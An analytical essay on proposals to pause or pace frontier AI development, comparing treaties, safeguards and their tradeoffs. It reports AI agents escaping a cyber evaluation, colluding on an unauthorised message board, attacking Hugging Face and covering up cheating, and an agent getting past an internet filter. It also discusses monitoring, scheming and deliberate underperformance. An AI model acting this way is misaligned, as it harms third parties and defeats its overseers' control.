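The scenario also includes Plan S, a full shutdown, which commenters in the online discussion of its release took to mean a delay of more than 25 years. One said the authors prefer Plan A because they expect any such treaty to collapse eventually and the arms race to resume, so they would slow AI only enough to let alignment research get ahead. Another thought the authors preferred it because they don't see what people would do differently with the extra years. The preference isn't strong, since a reply on behalf of the authors called Plan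 S a serious proposal that might even be better than Plan A.

Which of the two agreements is better depends on how hard alignment is, even for people who agree about how long a treaty would last. Suppose either agreement has a 3 percent chance of collapsing each year, and a collapse wastes all the time gained. One person thinks humanity's chance of survival is 93 percent after a completed ten-year delay (Greenblatt's figure for Plan A), 99 percent after 25 years, and 50 percent if the agreement collapses. Another, who holds the default-catastrophe view, puts the same chances at 10, 50 and 1 percent.

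| | Ten-year delay | 25-year shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the agreement lasts | 74% | 47% |
| Chance of survival, first person | 82% | 73% |
| Chance of survival, second person | 8% | 24% |

The first person should prefer the shorter delay because a long agreement is more likely to fail before it ends. The second should accept that risk because ten years would almost certainly not be enough. The longer agreement is less risky than it appears in the table, since a collapse would waste only part of the time gained. Researchers would keep what they had learned.

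### Objections to Plan A

One participant in the discussion objected that limits on data centres would not be enough. Researchers might find an algorithm so efficient that modest hardware could run a superhuman AI, and if they published it, nobody could take it back. The objector wanted governments to restrict the publication and teaching of AI research, much as MIRI's draft treaty would, and wanted China and the United States to station officials in each other's laboratories. The objector put the chance of extinction or a permanent loss of human control at 98 percent if research continued roughly as it does now.

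Defenders of Plan A replied that it already includes considerable efforts to slow algorithmic progress, and that about 90 percent of this progress depends on large amounts of computing power. They also thought that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks and the companies' safety cases. They added that if only the American and Chinese governments knew the efficient algorithm, each could run it secretly, so the deal would last only if both feared misalignment enough not to use the algorithm even when nobody could catch them. The objector conceded that this situation would still be very bad, with a 95 percent chance of extinction within three years, but valued secrecy mainly because it would delay reaching that point.

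Another participant noticed that suppressing progress on algorithms while the number of chips grows also makes any breakthrough more dangerous, because so many chips would be ready to run it. At the rate of progress that Scher and colleagues cite, releasing three years of suppressed improvements at once would make each existing chip as useful for training as 27 are now. A variant called Plan A* would therefore heavily restrict the supply of chips and let research on algorithms continue. Its supporter thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

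Supporters of Plan S also suggested that people could use the extra time to enhance human intelligence, which Yudkowsky and Soares favour too, and leave the decision about superintelligence to wiser successors. One supporter compared building superintelligence now to making an irreversible life decision while drunk, and thought humanity might be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon. One of the scenario's authors replied that enhanced people might just build superintelligence faster, and thought it very unlikely that most people would adopt enhancement within even 60 years. If so, the shutdown would have to last much longer than 25 years to produce a wiser public, although a small number of enhanced researchers could be useful sooner.

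### The case for building brakes

Joseph Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, examined the general argument for slowing down. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, divides the ability to develop AI safely into three "security factors":

- Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely.
- Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given development is.
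- Capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it.

Suppose developers can build the next generation of AI in 12 months but need 18 to make it safe. They might be able to cut the 18 months to 12 by speeding up safety work, for example by using AI for alignment research. If they can't, they must wait six months after they could have built it. They need risk evaluation to identify the gap in advance.

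Carlsmith considers the basic case for restraint obvious. He argues that people who oppose it must either deny that humanity could realistically need to slow down to survive, or accept that in such cases "our plan is to die". He particularly stresses having the option to slow down, which he calls building the brakes. The option is worth having even for someone who doubts that AI will prove dangerous, provided the brakes don't require giving up too much and nobody misuses them.

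He is more doubtful that restraint would work in practice, especially between countries. Like Scher and colleagues, he expects better algorithms to weaken any limit on chips. Stopping all progress, which he calls "red-lighting", is also simpler than "green-lighting", or approving further steps once they are safe enough. An international body that approved new models would probably need to see the algorithms behind them, and countries may not want to share these with rivals. Governments could stop everything first and work out a method of approval later, but if the stop didn't hold for long, they would need the method quickly. MIRI's draft treaty is mainly a system for red-lighting, while Plan A depends on green-lighting for ten years.

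Restraint could also make things worse. Carlsmith worries most that international restraint would concentrate power and centralise AI development, or let authoritarian governments gain ground. A badly designed slowdown might provoke a political backlash without making anyone safer, or leave an "overhang" of unused progress that later reaches a society unprepared for it. These objections apply to some designs much more than others. Centralisation, for instance, is a much more serious concern for a single international AI project than for a rule that every company must finish certain tests before it trains a larger model.

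### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build such brakes, in the form of technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing frontier AI development. More than 1,200 staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, including senior executives, signed the letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). It warns that companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone can understand or control.

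The employees who signed the open letter didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, which Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought was one reason so many of them could agree. The letter also avoids the words "pause" and "shutdown" and doesn't describe the worst risks in detail. An employee who fears one specific path, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, could therefore sign alongside someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone. Because the wording is broad, the 1,224 signatures don't show how many employees would support a slowdown once the tools for it existed.

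OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. OpenAI said that AI development might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was already moving toward this view after his company's agents broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that he told a podcast that companies might have to slow down to give society time to "harden around" new capabilities.

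### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Dario Amodei went further than the letter and argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow down now. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. His second was that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had acted as a group against targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned group could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

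When thousands of people called for a pause in 2023, Amodei saw little sense in one because researchers would have learned little in the extra time. Models then couldn't deceive people or act in the world in any significant way, so he compared studying them for alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from current models about how training goes wrong. He thinks spending an extra year or two on alignment before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Someone who thinks only much stronger models will reveal the hardest problems could apply his bacteria comparison to today's models.

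His plan has three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order:

1. Companies give outside evaluators continuous access similar to that of employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

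The third step could include agreements that differ greatly in ambition. Amodei hoped that Trump and Xi could soon agree to ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons. He saw a "speed limit" on AI progress as a longer-term goal, which he expected to be very difficult because of AI's military value. *Silly* (2026), a hostile blog post that quotes these remarks, objects that even the narrower ban would be unenforceable, since other countries might not detect a violation until someone used the weapon. A speed limit may be easier to verify, because rapid progress at the frontier still requires large numbers of chips, which governments can monitor, but governments have much less reason to agree to one.

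In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposed US legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier. He called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

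He argues that the risk of an AI disaster depends on what developers do, including how they train models, how well they can examine them, and whether they hold back a model when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. His position is close to the specific-stories view, since each of his examples is a failure that can be described and has a matching safeguard. Advocates of a halt can agree that choices matter and still think that no available choice makes superintelligence safe.

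### Replies from critics of pacing

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz calls Amodei's position the "operational excellence" theory of alignment. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, but finds no explanation of why Amodei expects this to remain true of superintelligence, or why Anthropic would notice in time if it didn't. He also points out that Amodei's first reason for opposing a pause, that authoritarian states might get ahead, applies to a one-sided pause, and he wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. If Amodei wouldn't, his opposition is based on the benefits of AI and his confidence in safety, and better verification would not change his mind.

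Another difficulty with Greenblatt's Plans C and D is that they end in a handoff to AI. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz says the only way he knows to avoid a handoff without doing something at least as bad is not to build superintelligence. The OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak proposes keeping people in control by using monitoring and well-aligned AIs to contain badly aligned ones. Mowshowitz thinks this would require a limit on the speed of AI progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. A slower pace gives people more time to prepare for a handoff or avoid it, but they would still have to decide which to do.

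Critics of the companies also doubt that competition prevents the people in charge from stopping. AI Impacts, a research group, asks what would keep Altman, Amodei, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind from negotiating a mutual pause, since all four say AI is very dangerous. China's leader would also have to take part, but nobody seems to have established that he would refuse. The question is a good one, but a pause would also need the cooperation of the four men's investors, their governments and any company willing to replace theirs.

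Some advocates want companies and countries to stop even if nobody else does. The blogger Scott Alexander calls this strategy SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", and argues against it. Mowshowitz summarises his reasoning in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Alexander uses "Plan A" for any plan that works towards a global pause and "Plan C" for everything else. He prefers Plan A but thinks it will probably fail, so humanity also needs companies whose leaders and staff take alignment seriously. If the most careful people all leave, Plan C becomes less likely to succeed. Mowshowitz replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue, and that people who quit while raising the alarm have clearly had an effect. He also thinks the practical differences are smaller than they appear. Alexander's argument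 is much weaker for someone who thinks Plan C almost never works, because they would give up very little by quitting.

### How much time a lead can buy

A country that slows down alone can gain only as much time as its lead. Suppose Chinese developers are six months behind American ones, as Scher and colleagues estimated, and keep working at full speed. If the Americans slow to half speed, the Chinese catch up after 12 months. By then the Americans have made six months' worth of progress, so they have gained six months for safety work. If they slow to 90 percent of full speed, the Chinese catch up after 60 months. The Americans have made 54 months' worth of progress in that time, so they have again gained six months.

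More generally, if a country with a lead of L months slows to a fraction f of full speed, its rival catches up after L/(1−f) months. The time gained is (1−f) times that, which is always L. A halt by one country uses up its lead faster than pacing does, but both gain the same amount of time. The same calculation applies to a single company, which is why Greenblatt gives the leading one only two to nine months under Plan C.

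A six-month lead is therefore too short to provide Amodei's extra year or two, so either China must slow down too or the lead must grow. Amodei wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, protect models better against theft, and stop companies from training on a rival model's answers without permission, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The calculation also assumes that Chinese developers don't depend on American progress. If they partly follow American models, a slower United States would slow them as well, and the time gained would exceed the lead. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does, especially when he considers whether China would push the frontier much further on its own.

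### Competition between companies

Companies in the same country face a similar problem. Axios compared it to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing to compete whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they both stopped. An enforceable agreement could solve this, but competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. Amodei asked for waivers so that companies could coordinate their pace. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reported Altman's answer that they didn't need to wait for an exemption or new legislation.

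Altman and Amodei are partly talking about different things. Altman wanted companies to develop shared standards for misalignment, monitoring and safety, which several firms can probably do without agreeing to sell less. An agreement to limit how quickly they improve their products is much more like the kind that competition law forbids. Amodei also wants companies to start with voluntary standards while legislation is under way. If the standards are demanding enough, meeting them will slow development without a separate agreement about speed.

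Slowing AI development also requires a way to measure its speed. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred "pacing" to "pause". MIRI's draft avoids much of this problem by limiting computation, which inspectors can count. A limit on capabilities would correspond more closely to the danger, but companies could dispute every test, and models might deliberately underperform.

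### The US and Chinese governments

Neither government welcomed Amodei's proposal in September. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance. This criticism had some basis, because Amodei's essay combined an offer of cooperation with a plan to keep China behind. In *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times, Falcucci wrote that China was unlikely to negotiate with people who called it a "grave danger". He suggested starting from what both sides stand to lose, as in the Cold War talks on limiting nuclear arms.

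Changing the language would not remove the conflict of interests between the United States and China. If both countries slow to half speed, a six-month lead becomes a twelve-month lead, because the country behind needs twice as long to make the same progress. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently second, and that the United States should be prepared to threaten to throttle China's AI development to encourage a mutual deal. On this view, the United States can bargain with export controls. Amodei wants to keep them in place while the two countries coordinate, which leaves the United States with less to offer.

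*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes a pact that doesn't need trust, with agreed warning signs and enforceable brakes. Each side has reason to hold back only if it is confident enough that the other is holding back too. The pact resembles an if-then commitment between governments and would depend on tests that both accept.

Despite their public positions, the US and China agreed at their summit in late September to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries were setting up a direct channel to warn each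 other about serious AI incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik, 2026, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*), but he didn't mention slowing AI development.

Even the warning channel needs much preparation. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo said each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on when to notify each other, for example when an AI agent breaks into computer systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September summit's limited results might already be close to the most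 that relations between the two countries allow, because China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

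## Where the recommendations conflict

Someone could support a treaty, stricter tests and AI control at once. She would have to set priorities because money and staff are limited, and some measures would also interfere with others. A safeguard that works well may weaken support for a halt, while halting development may prevent safety researchers from getting the models they want to study.

### Safeguards that postpone failure

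The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. Chalk is a safety device, but here it would only let her climb higher before she fell, so an onlooker should refuse to give her any. They argue that making AI safer could be a mistake for the same reason. Their argument has four premises:

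1. AI will suffer a safety failure at some point. By a failure they mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

It follows that people should not make AI safer. The three philosophers offer this as a puzzle, because the reasoning looks sound but the conclusion looks absurd. They don't extend the argument to safety in general, since sterilising a scalpel, for example, doesn't let it grow more dangerous.

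An optimist can reject the first premise and say that safety may improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this because fallible people have to write and enforce the safety rules, and because approaching perfect safety requires increasingly precise control, which causing damage does not. In darts, for example, hitting the inner tenth of the bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye. AI could help with safety, but it would also become better at causing harm. Even if safety and danger stayed balanced on average, the balance would fluctuate, and a single moment when danger was ahead could be enough for a catastrophe.

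The argument applies less clearly to measures that limit the damage from a failure. Cappelen and colleagues grant that handles fixed to the cliff might be a great idea even if they helped the climber get higher, because she could grab them as she fell. Some of the targeted safeguards described earlier, such as faster containment of epidemics, resemble the handles more than the chalk.

The argument also covers only the first failure. In another of the philosophers' examples, a terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town and then a city, and the police can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack larger, because it hits the town, but the police should obviously save the village. Letting a small disaster happen can be better only if it makes a later, larger one less likely.

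Suppose a small AI disaster would kill 10,000 people and has a 20 percent chance of provoking measures that prevent a later one, which would otherwise kill 10 million. Without a safeguard, expected deaths are 10,000 + 0.8 × 10 million, or about 8 million. A safeguard would prevent the small disaster, and therefore also the reaction to it. If the safeguard and the time it buys have a 10 percent chance of preventing the later disaster, expected deaths are 9 million. If they have a 30 percent chance, expected deaths are 7 million. The safeguard therefore reduces expected deaths if it is at least about as likely to prevent the later disaster as the reaction to the small one would have been.

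Cappelen and colleagues reply that nobody can be sure the large disaster is coming regardless, and that destroying the village might lead the town to protect itself. This is fair, but it makes their argument depend on a guess about how people react to disasters. Many people who worry about AI make the same guess. The notes to Shapira's *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, an episode of the podcast Doom Debates, quote Holly Elmore, director of the campaign group PauseAI US, on the common hope that the first disasters will be large enough to convince everyone but small enough to survive. Elmore herself warns that we might not see the disaster coming.

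The argument doesn't apply equally to everyone with the default-catastrophe view. Someone who expects the first serious failure to kill everybody doesn't expect any survivable failures that a safeguard could prevent, so to her a safeguard that delays the failure is simply a gain. Cappelen and colleagues note that Yudkowsky worries about AGI as a sudden event, whereas they describe a gradual process. Their argument applies best if AI fails in survivable ways for years before it becomes able to destroy humanity. It also assumes that people keep developing more powerful AI. If they can be persuaded to stop, safeguards may delay catastrophe long enough for that to happen.

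### Safety as a reason to continue

Safeguards could also do harm by making AI look safe. Cappelen and colleagues write that AI that seems safe will attract more money, which will bring dangerous AI sooner. Campaigners for a halt make a similar complaint about particular companies. Elmore told Shapira that nobody can be serious about safety and work at Anthropic. Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, a commentary hostile to both sides, reports that a "MisAnthropic Statement" accuses the company of exploiting its reputation for safety to advance its commercial and political ambitions. The signatories include Soares, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety.

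Scott Alexander also responds to this complaint when he argues against stopping unilaterally, since he thinks humanity will need careful companies if a global pause fails. Mowshowitz summarises him as expecting no pause in a large share of the futures in which humanity survives.

The dispute is partly about how much faster AI advances because careful people work on it, which nobody has measured. If Anthropic's safety staff all resigned and investors moved their money to a less careful company, the resignations would achieve little. If governments decide they needn't act because of the company's reputation, its safety work could lose more time than it gains. Both effects probably exist. The employees' July letter is some evidence that people inside the companies can increase political will as well as reduce it.

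### Alignment work that speeds up AI

The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) raises a different objection to safety work in *ASI existential risk*. He argues that much alignment work speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities without making the world less vulnerable to them. He thinks the main danger is the power that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would give to whoever uses it, whether or not it escapes control.

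Nielsen's argument starts from what he calls a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap and easy to make and could kill nearly everyone. Nobody knows of one, and Nielsen doesn't claim to know that one exists. But an AI that understands the world deeply enough to cure diseases will also come across dangerous knowledge close to the useful kind. Quantum mechanics, for example, led to modern electronics and much of molecular biology, but also to nuclear weapons.

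An aligned AI could refuse to share such knowledge. Nielsen thinks refusals won't last, because understanding reality is a clear target for a developer, while the list of things an AI shouldn't reveal depends on social agreement that keeps shifting. Armed forces, open-source groups and rival companies will set different limits. They can also reuse the techniques that made the safe model to build an unsafe one more cheaply. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of further training made a published model much more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic agent.

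A few people would want to use a recipe for ruin. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, including trained scientists. A historian whom Nielsen quotes says the police found enough of the cult's nerve agent to kill over four million people. Its attacks killed dozens, partly because its members weren't competent enough to do worse. Nielsen fears that superintelligence would give such groups the competence Aum Shinrikyo lacked.

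Nielsen thinks the best reply is that societies usually allow an innovation and deal with its problems as they appear, for example by controlling laboratory equipment or screening orders for genetic material. He agrees that this has worked thousands of times and will keep working in the short term, but he doubts that it will work if capabilities jump. Experts can fail to foresee such a jump, as Admiral William Leahy did in 1945 when he assured President Truman, speaking as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off.

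On this account, whether alignment work does net harm depends on how much it accelerates AI. Suppose that superintelligence has a 40 percent chance of being fatally misaligned, and that if it isn't, people have a 20 percent chance of destroying themselves with what it discovers. The chance of survival is then 0.6 × 0.8, or 48 percent. Suppose alignment research halves the first risk but raises the second by bringing superintelligence forward, when societies are less prepared. The chance of survival rises to 60 percent if the second risk becomes 25 percent, but falls to 40 percent if it becomes 50 percent. If the second risk doubles to 40 percent, the chance of survival stays at 48 percent.

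Some research is much more likely than the rest to have this side effect. A method that makes a model follow instructions reliably also makes it a better product. Detecting whether a model is lying adds less to what the model can do, although it may still give a company the confidence to go ahead. Cappelen and colleagues quote Hendrycks's warning that safety and general capabilities are often, though not always, "hard to disentangle".

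Stephen Casper, an incoming professor of public policy at the Harvard Kennedy School, objects to alignment research for another reason. In Shapira's *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, he says he supports a pause and would also like to halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals. He fears that a handful of companies will control extremely powerful AI while the public grows weaker, and he thinks a perfectly obedient superintelligence would make that easier. Extinction worries him relatively little. Shapira also supports a pause but believes companies do too little alignment research, so he asked Casper not to bring this objection into the debate.

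Nielsen and Casper both show that one can support slowing AI down without accepting MIRI's picture of the danger. Nielsen also rejects MIRI's hope of enhancing human intelligence during a halt, because he expects enhanced humans to find recipes for ruin too. In his view, greater intellectual power of any kind endangers the world as long as there is no defence against the resulting discoveries.

### Restricted access and concentrated power

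A safeguard against one path to catastrophe can make another more likely. In an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, Boaz Barak, writing in a personal capacity, covers several measures that may have this effect. He describes a choice between control, which restricts who can use advanced AI or learn how it works, and distribution, which spreads that access and knowledge widely.

| Measure | Danger it reduces | Danger it may increase |
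|---|---|---|
| Offering the strongest models only to trusted users | Misuse | Concentration of power |
| Releasing strong models widely | Concentration of power | Misuse |
| Keeping records of what users ask | Misuse | Surveillance |
| Pausing the training of new models but not sales | Misalignment in stronger models | Fiercer competition for customers |

The first measure, which is the most common, keeps criminals from using the model, but it also gives a company and a few government agencies a tool that journalists, courts and opposition parties lack. Barak imagines a government that uses AI agents to go after its political opponents. The agents wouldn't leak the plan or resign, as human officials might. He thinks people should decide whether to expose a user, so he opposes giving AI systems the independence to do it. He would instead have legislators, auditors, the press and ordinary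 citizens use strong AI to watch the government, which they can't do without access to it.

How sharply the recommendations conflict depends on the path to harm. Barak believes that AI will eventually help cybersecurity defenders more than attackers, because it can repair old software and give a small hospital the equivalent of a round-the-clock security team. In cybersecurity, he would put at least as much effort into equipping defenders as into blocking attackers. He is less sure about biological weapons, where he sees refusals by AI models as a way to gain time. He thinks governments should use that time to screen DNA orders and improve vaccines and protective equipment.

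A restriction can also set off an unintended chain of events. In one of Barak's scenarios, terrorists use AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic. The US government panics and withholds all new models from the public. Companies then use their best models only to do AI research and to serve the security services, while rumours spread about what those models can do. China stops publishing its models and starts an intensive secret programme. Eventually one side believes it has a large but temporary lead and strikes first. No single step is absurd, though a chain this long is unlikely to happen exactly as written.

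Barak also disagrees with reserving the most dangerous models for internal and military use. He argues that these uses are the riskiest and that failures there are more likely to go unnoticed. In his view, if a model is reliable enough to help train its successor, its developer should be able to make it safe enough to sell. He accepts that serving a billion users poses a different problem from using a model in a closed laboratory. But someone who believes a model is too dangerous to sell could use the same argument to conclude that the company shouldn't use or build it either.

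Supporters of a halt can argue that their proposal avoids this conflict because it would withhold stronger models from governments and companies as well as the public. But MIRI's draft treaty would give inspectors and the two founding governments great power over computing and research, and Barak warns that very intrusive verification could also concentrate power. He adds that a pause might entrench the leading companies, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty entrenched the states that already had nuclear weapons. He still thinks a verified pause should be one of the options, and he was pleasantly surprised that *AI 2040: Plan A* combines a slowdown with open research and wide access to AI.

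### Research that needs stronger models

People who rely on evaluations and control learn mostly by testing each new model. A halt would leave them without new models to test, and MIRI itself thinks the hardest alignment problems may appear only in very capable models, which nobody would build during a halt.

Barak's view of alignment depends heavily on such learning. He describes today's models as having "bounded misalignment", meaning that a model may cheat at a task or break a rule to finish it, but doesn't pretend to do the task while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal. If so, developers can use one AI to monitor another without much fear that the two will conspire. Barak can't rule out that scheming will emerge in stronger models. His plan for catching it requires training those models and monitoring them throughout, so that developers notice scheming before a model is good enough to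 hide it.

Barak thinks misalignment will either grow or shrink as AI improves, because it would be a strange coincidence if it stayed exactly constant. He is optimistic that developers can make it shrink through investment and good execution, without new discoveries. But he doesn't claim that the present course is safe, and according to Mowshowitz, he has written that people would quickly lose control on it. Someone who advocates a halt could accept all of this and still object to building more capable AI to see whether misalignment shrinks, because if it grows, developers will find out by building the more misaligned systems.

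Researchers would also have a lot to study during a halt. Suppose that each year they learn half of what remains to be learned from an existing model. After three years they know 87.5 percent of it, and the tenth year adds only a tenth of a percentage point. If that is roughly right, a halt of a few years would do little harm to safety research, but in a halt of several decades researchers would have to rely on theory or on a few supervised projects with stronger models. When new models arrive every few months, researchers move on before they have learned most of what they could from each one. In this respect, pacing and a halt with a planned restart are both compromises.

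The details of the halt matter as well. Barak lists six activities that a pause might cover:

- training new and larger models
- improving existing ones
- all AI research
- only the research that makes AI more capable
- expanding the use of AI
- continuing to run existing models

A pause on capabilities research alone would leave safety researchers with everything they have now, while a pause on all AI research would end their work. MIRI's draft falls between these because people could still study existing models. Its inspectors would have to distinguish safety research from capabilities research, which Barak, like Hendrycks, considers difficult.

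### Too much regulation or too little

Disagreements about regulation often reflect how bad people think each kind of mistake would be. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) writes that stopping dangerous AI soon is far more important than avoiding too much regulation, which she thinks has minuscule stakes by comparison. She expects badly designed rules mostly to slow AI by accident, so she counts them as the same small mistake as overregulating. She also thinks that if people stopped AI development, there would be little risk of their not resuming it for an extremely long time. She compares those who worry about this to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames, in case they never get warm again.

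Three weeks later, a forum user called wolajacy (2026) argued almost the reverse in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*. Wolajacy thinks never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. The post attributes AI progress to long-run improvements in computing hardware and to the enormous sums investors are now spending. Investment depends on momentum, so a pause would probably cause an "AI winter", a period of little funding or interest, and a restart would be hard.

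Under the break-even rule from earlier, the case for a halt depends heavily on the chance that it becomes permanent. Suppose a temporary halt does one hundredth as much harm as a catastrophe. It is then worthwhile if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by more than one percentage point. If there is also a 10 percent chance that people never restart, and that would be as bad as a catastrophe, the halt has to cut the risk by more than 11 points. With a 50 percent chance of never restarting, it has to cut the risk by more than 51 points. Someone who puts the total risk at 90 percent might accept a halt even in this last case. Someone who puts it at 15 percent could not, and could accept a 10 percent chance of never restarting only if the halt removed most of that risk.

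An AI winter is a poor reason to expect that AI development would never resume. Even on wolajacy's account, hardware keeps improving without the investors, which would make a restart cheaper every year. The concern about a permanent halt is stronger for MIRI's draft, which also restricts research on better chips and has no end date. But the draft leaves existing chips in place, and governments with a military and economic interest in AI would have good reasons to use them. Grace's low estimate seems more plausible for a short halt than for one that lasts decades, because laws and attitudes become harder to change over a long halt.

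Grace's claim about badly designed rules is weaker. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni told an interviewer that he was terrified of what the democratic process does when it tries to regulate something people don't understand, especially out of fear. He still agrees that governments should regulate AI, as Schlott reports in *The Biggest AI Risk May Be the Rush to Regulate It*. In Barak's scenario, a frightened government restricts public access and causes a secret arms race, which makes AI more dangerous without slowing it down. Grace could reply that most mistakes won't be of this kind, and she may be right, but that depends on the rule. A badly designed limit on the size of training runs will probably slow progress, while a badly designed rule about who may use a model can easily move the danger elsewhere.

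### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks, the agents broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible.

OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published reports on 26 August. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. According to METR, they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation was scored, and less to steal the answers.

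OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to identify the agents as its own, and by then the victim had gone public. The records contained enough evidence for OpenAI's later monitoring system to raise an alert before the break-in, but in July OpenAI had nothing that could recognise that evidence.

People with the default-catastrophe view see this as the kind of failure they predicted. Nobody told the agents to attack a company, but an ordinary task gave them a reason to, and their containment failed. The harm was limited because the agents' goals were modest and their abilities were limited. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, formerly of AISI, treated the attack as a warning shot in her post *We have been warned*, listed in the notes to Shapira's *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?* (2026). Someone who agrees with her will also notice that the harm came from a safety measure,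 since the evaluation was meant to find out how dangerous the agents were.

People with the specific-stories view can describe the same events as a series of steps: the agents found a way to communicate secretly, got out of the test environment and attacked an outside system. Better engineering could have stopped them at each step. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, published in Breakthrough Journal, takes this approach. Its two writers made their careers in environmental policy and claim no expertise in AI. They see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but they don't dismiss the incident, in which the agents also violated instructions and covered up cheating. They write that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous, and that people should examine the actual pathways to catastrophe. They expect the remedies to be closer at hand and less sweeping than either alarmists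 or their critics suppose.

### The pauses that followed

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. The company tightened the rules for internal work on Astra and built the monitoring system and the test with planted targets described earlier.

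Anthropic also responded to its own models' break-ins by halting outside parties' cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, pausing the training environments it considered riskier.

These measures didn't end the problem. On 20 September an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. By 25 September it had said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, and would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked the pause to different incidents, in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

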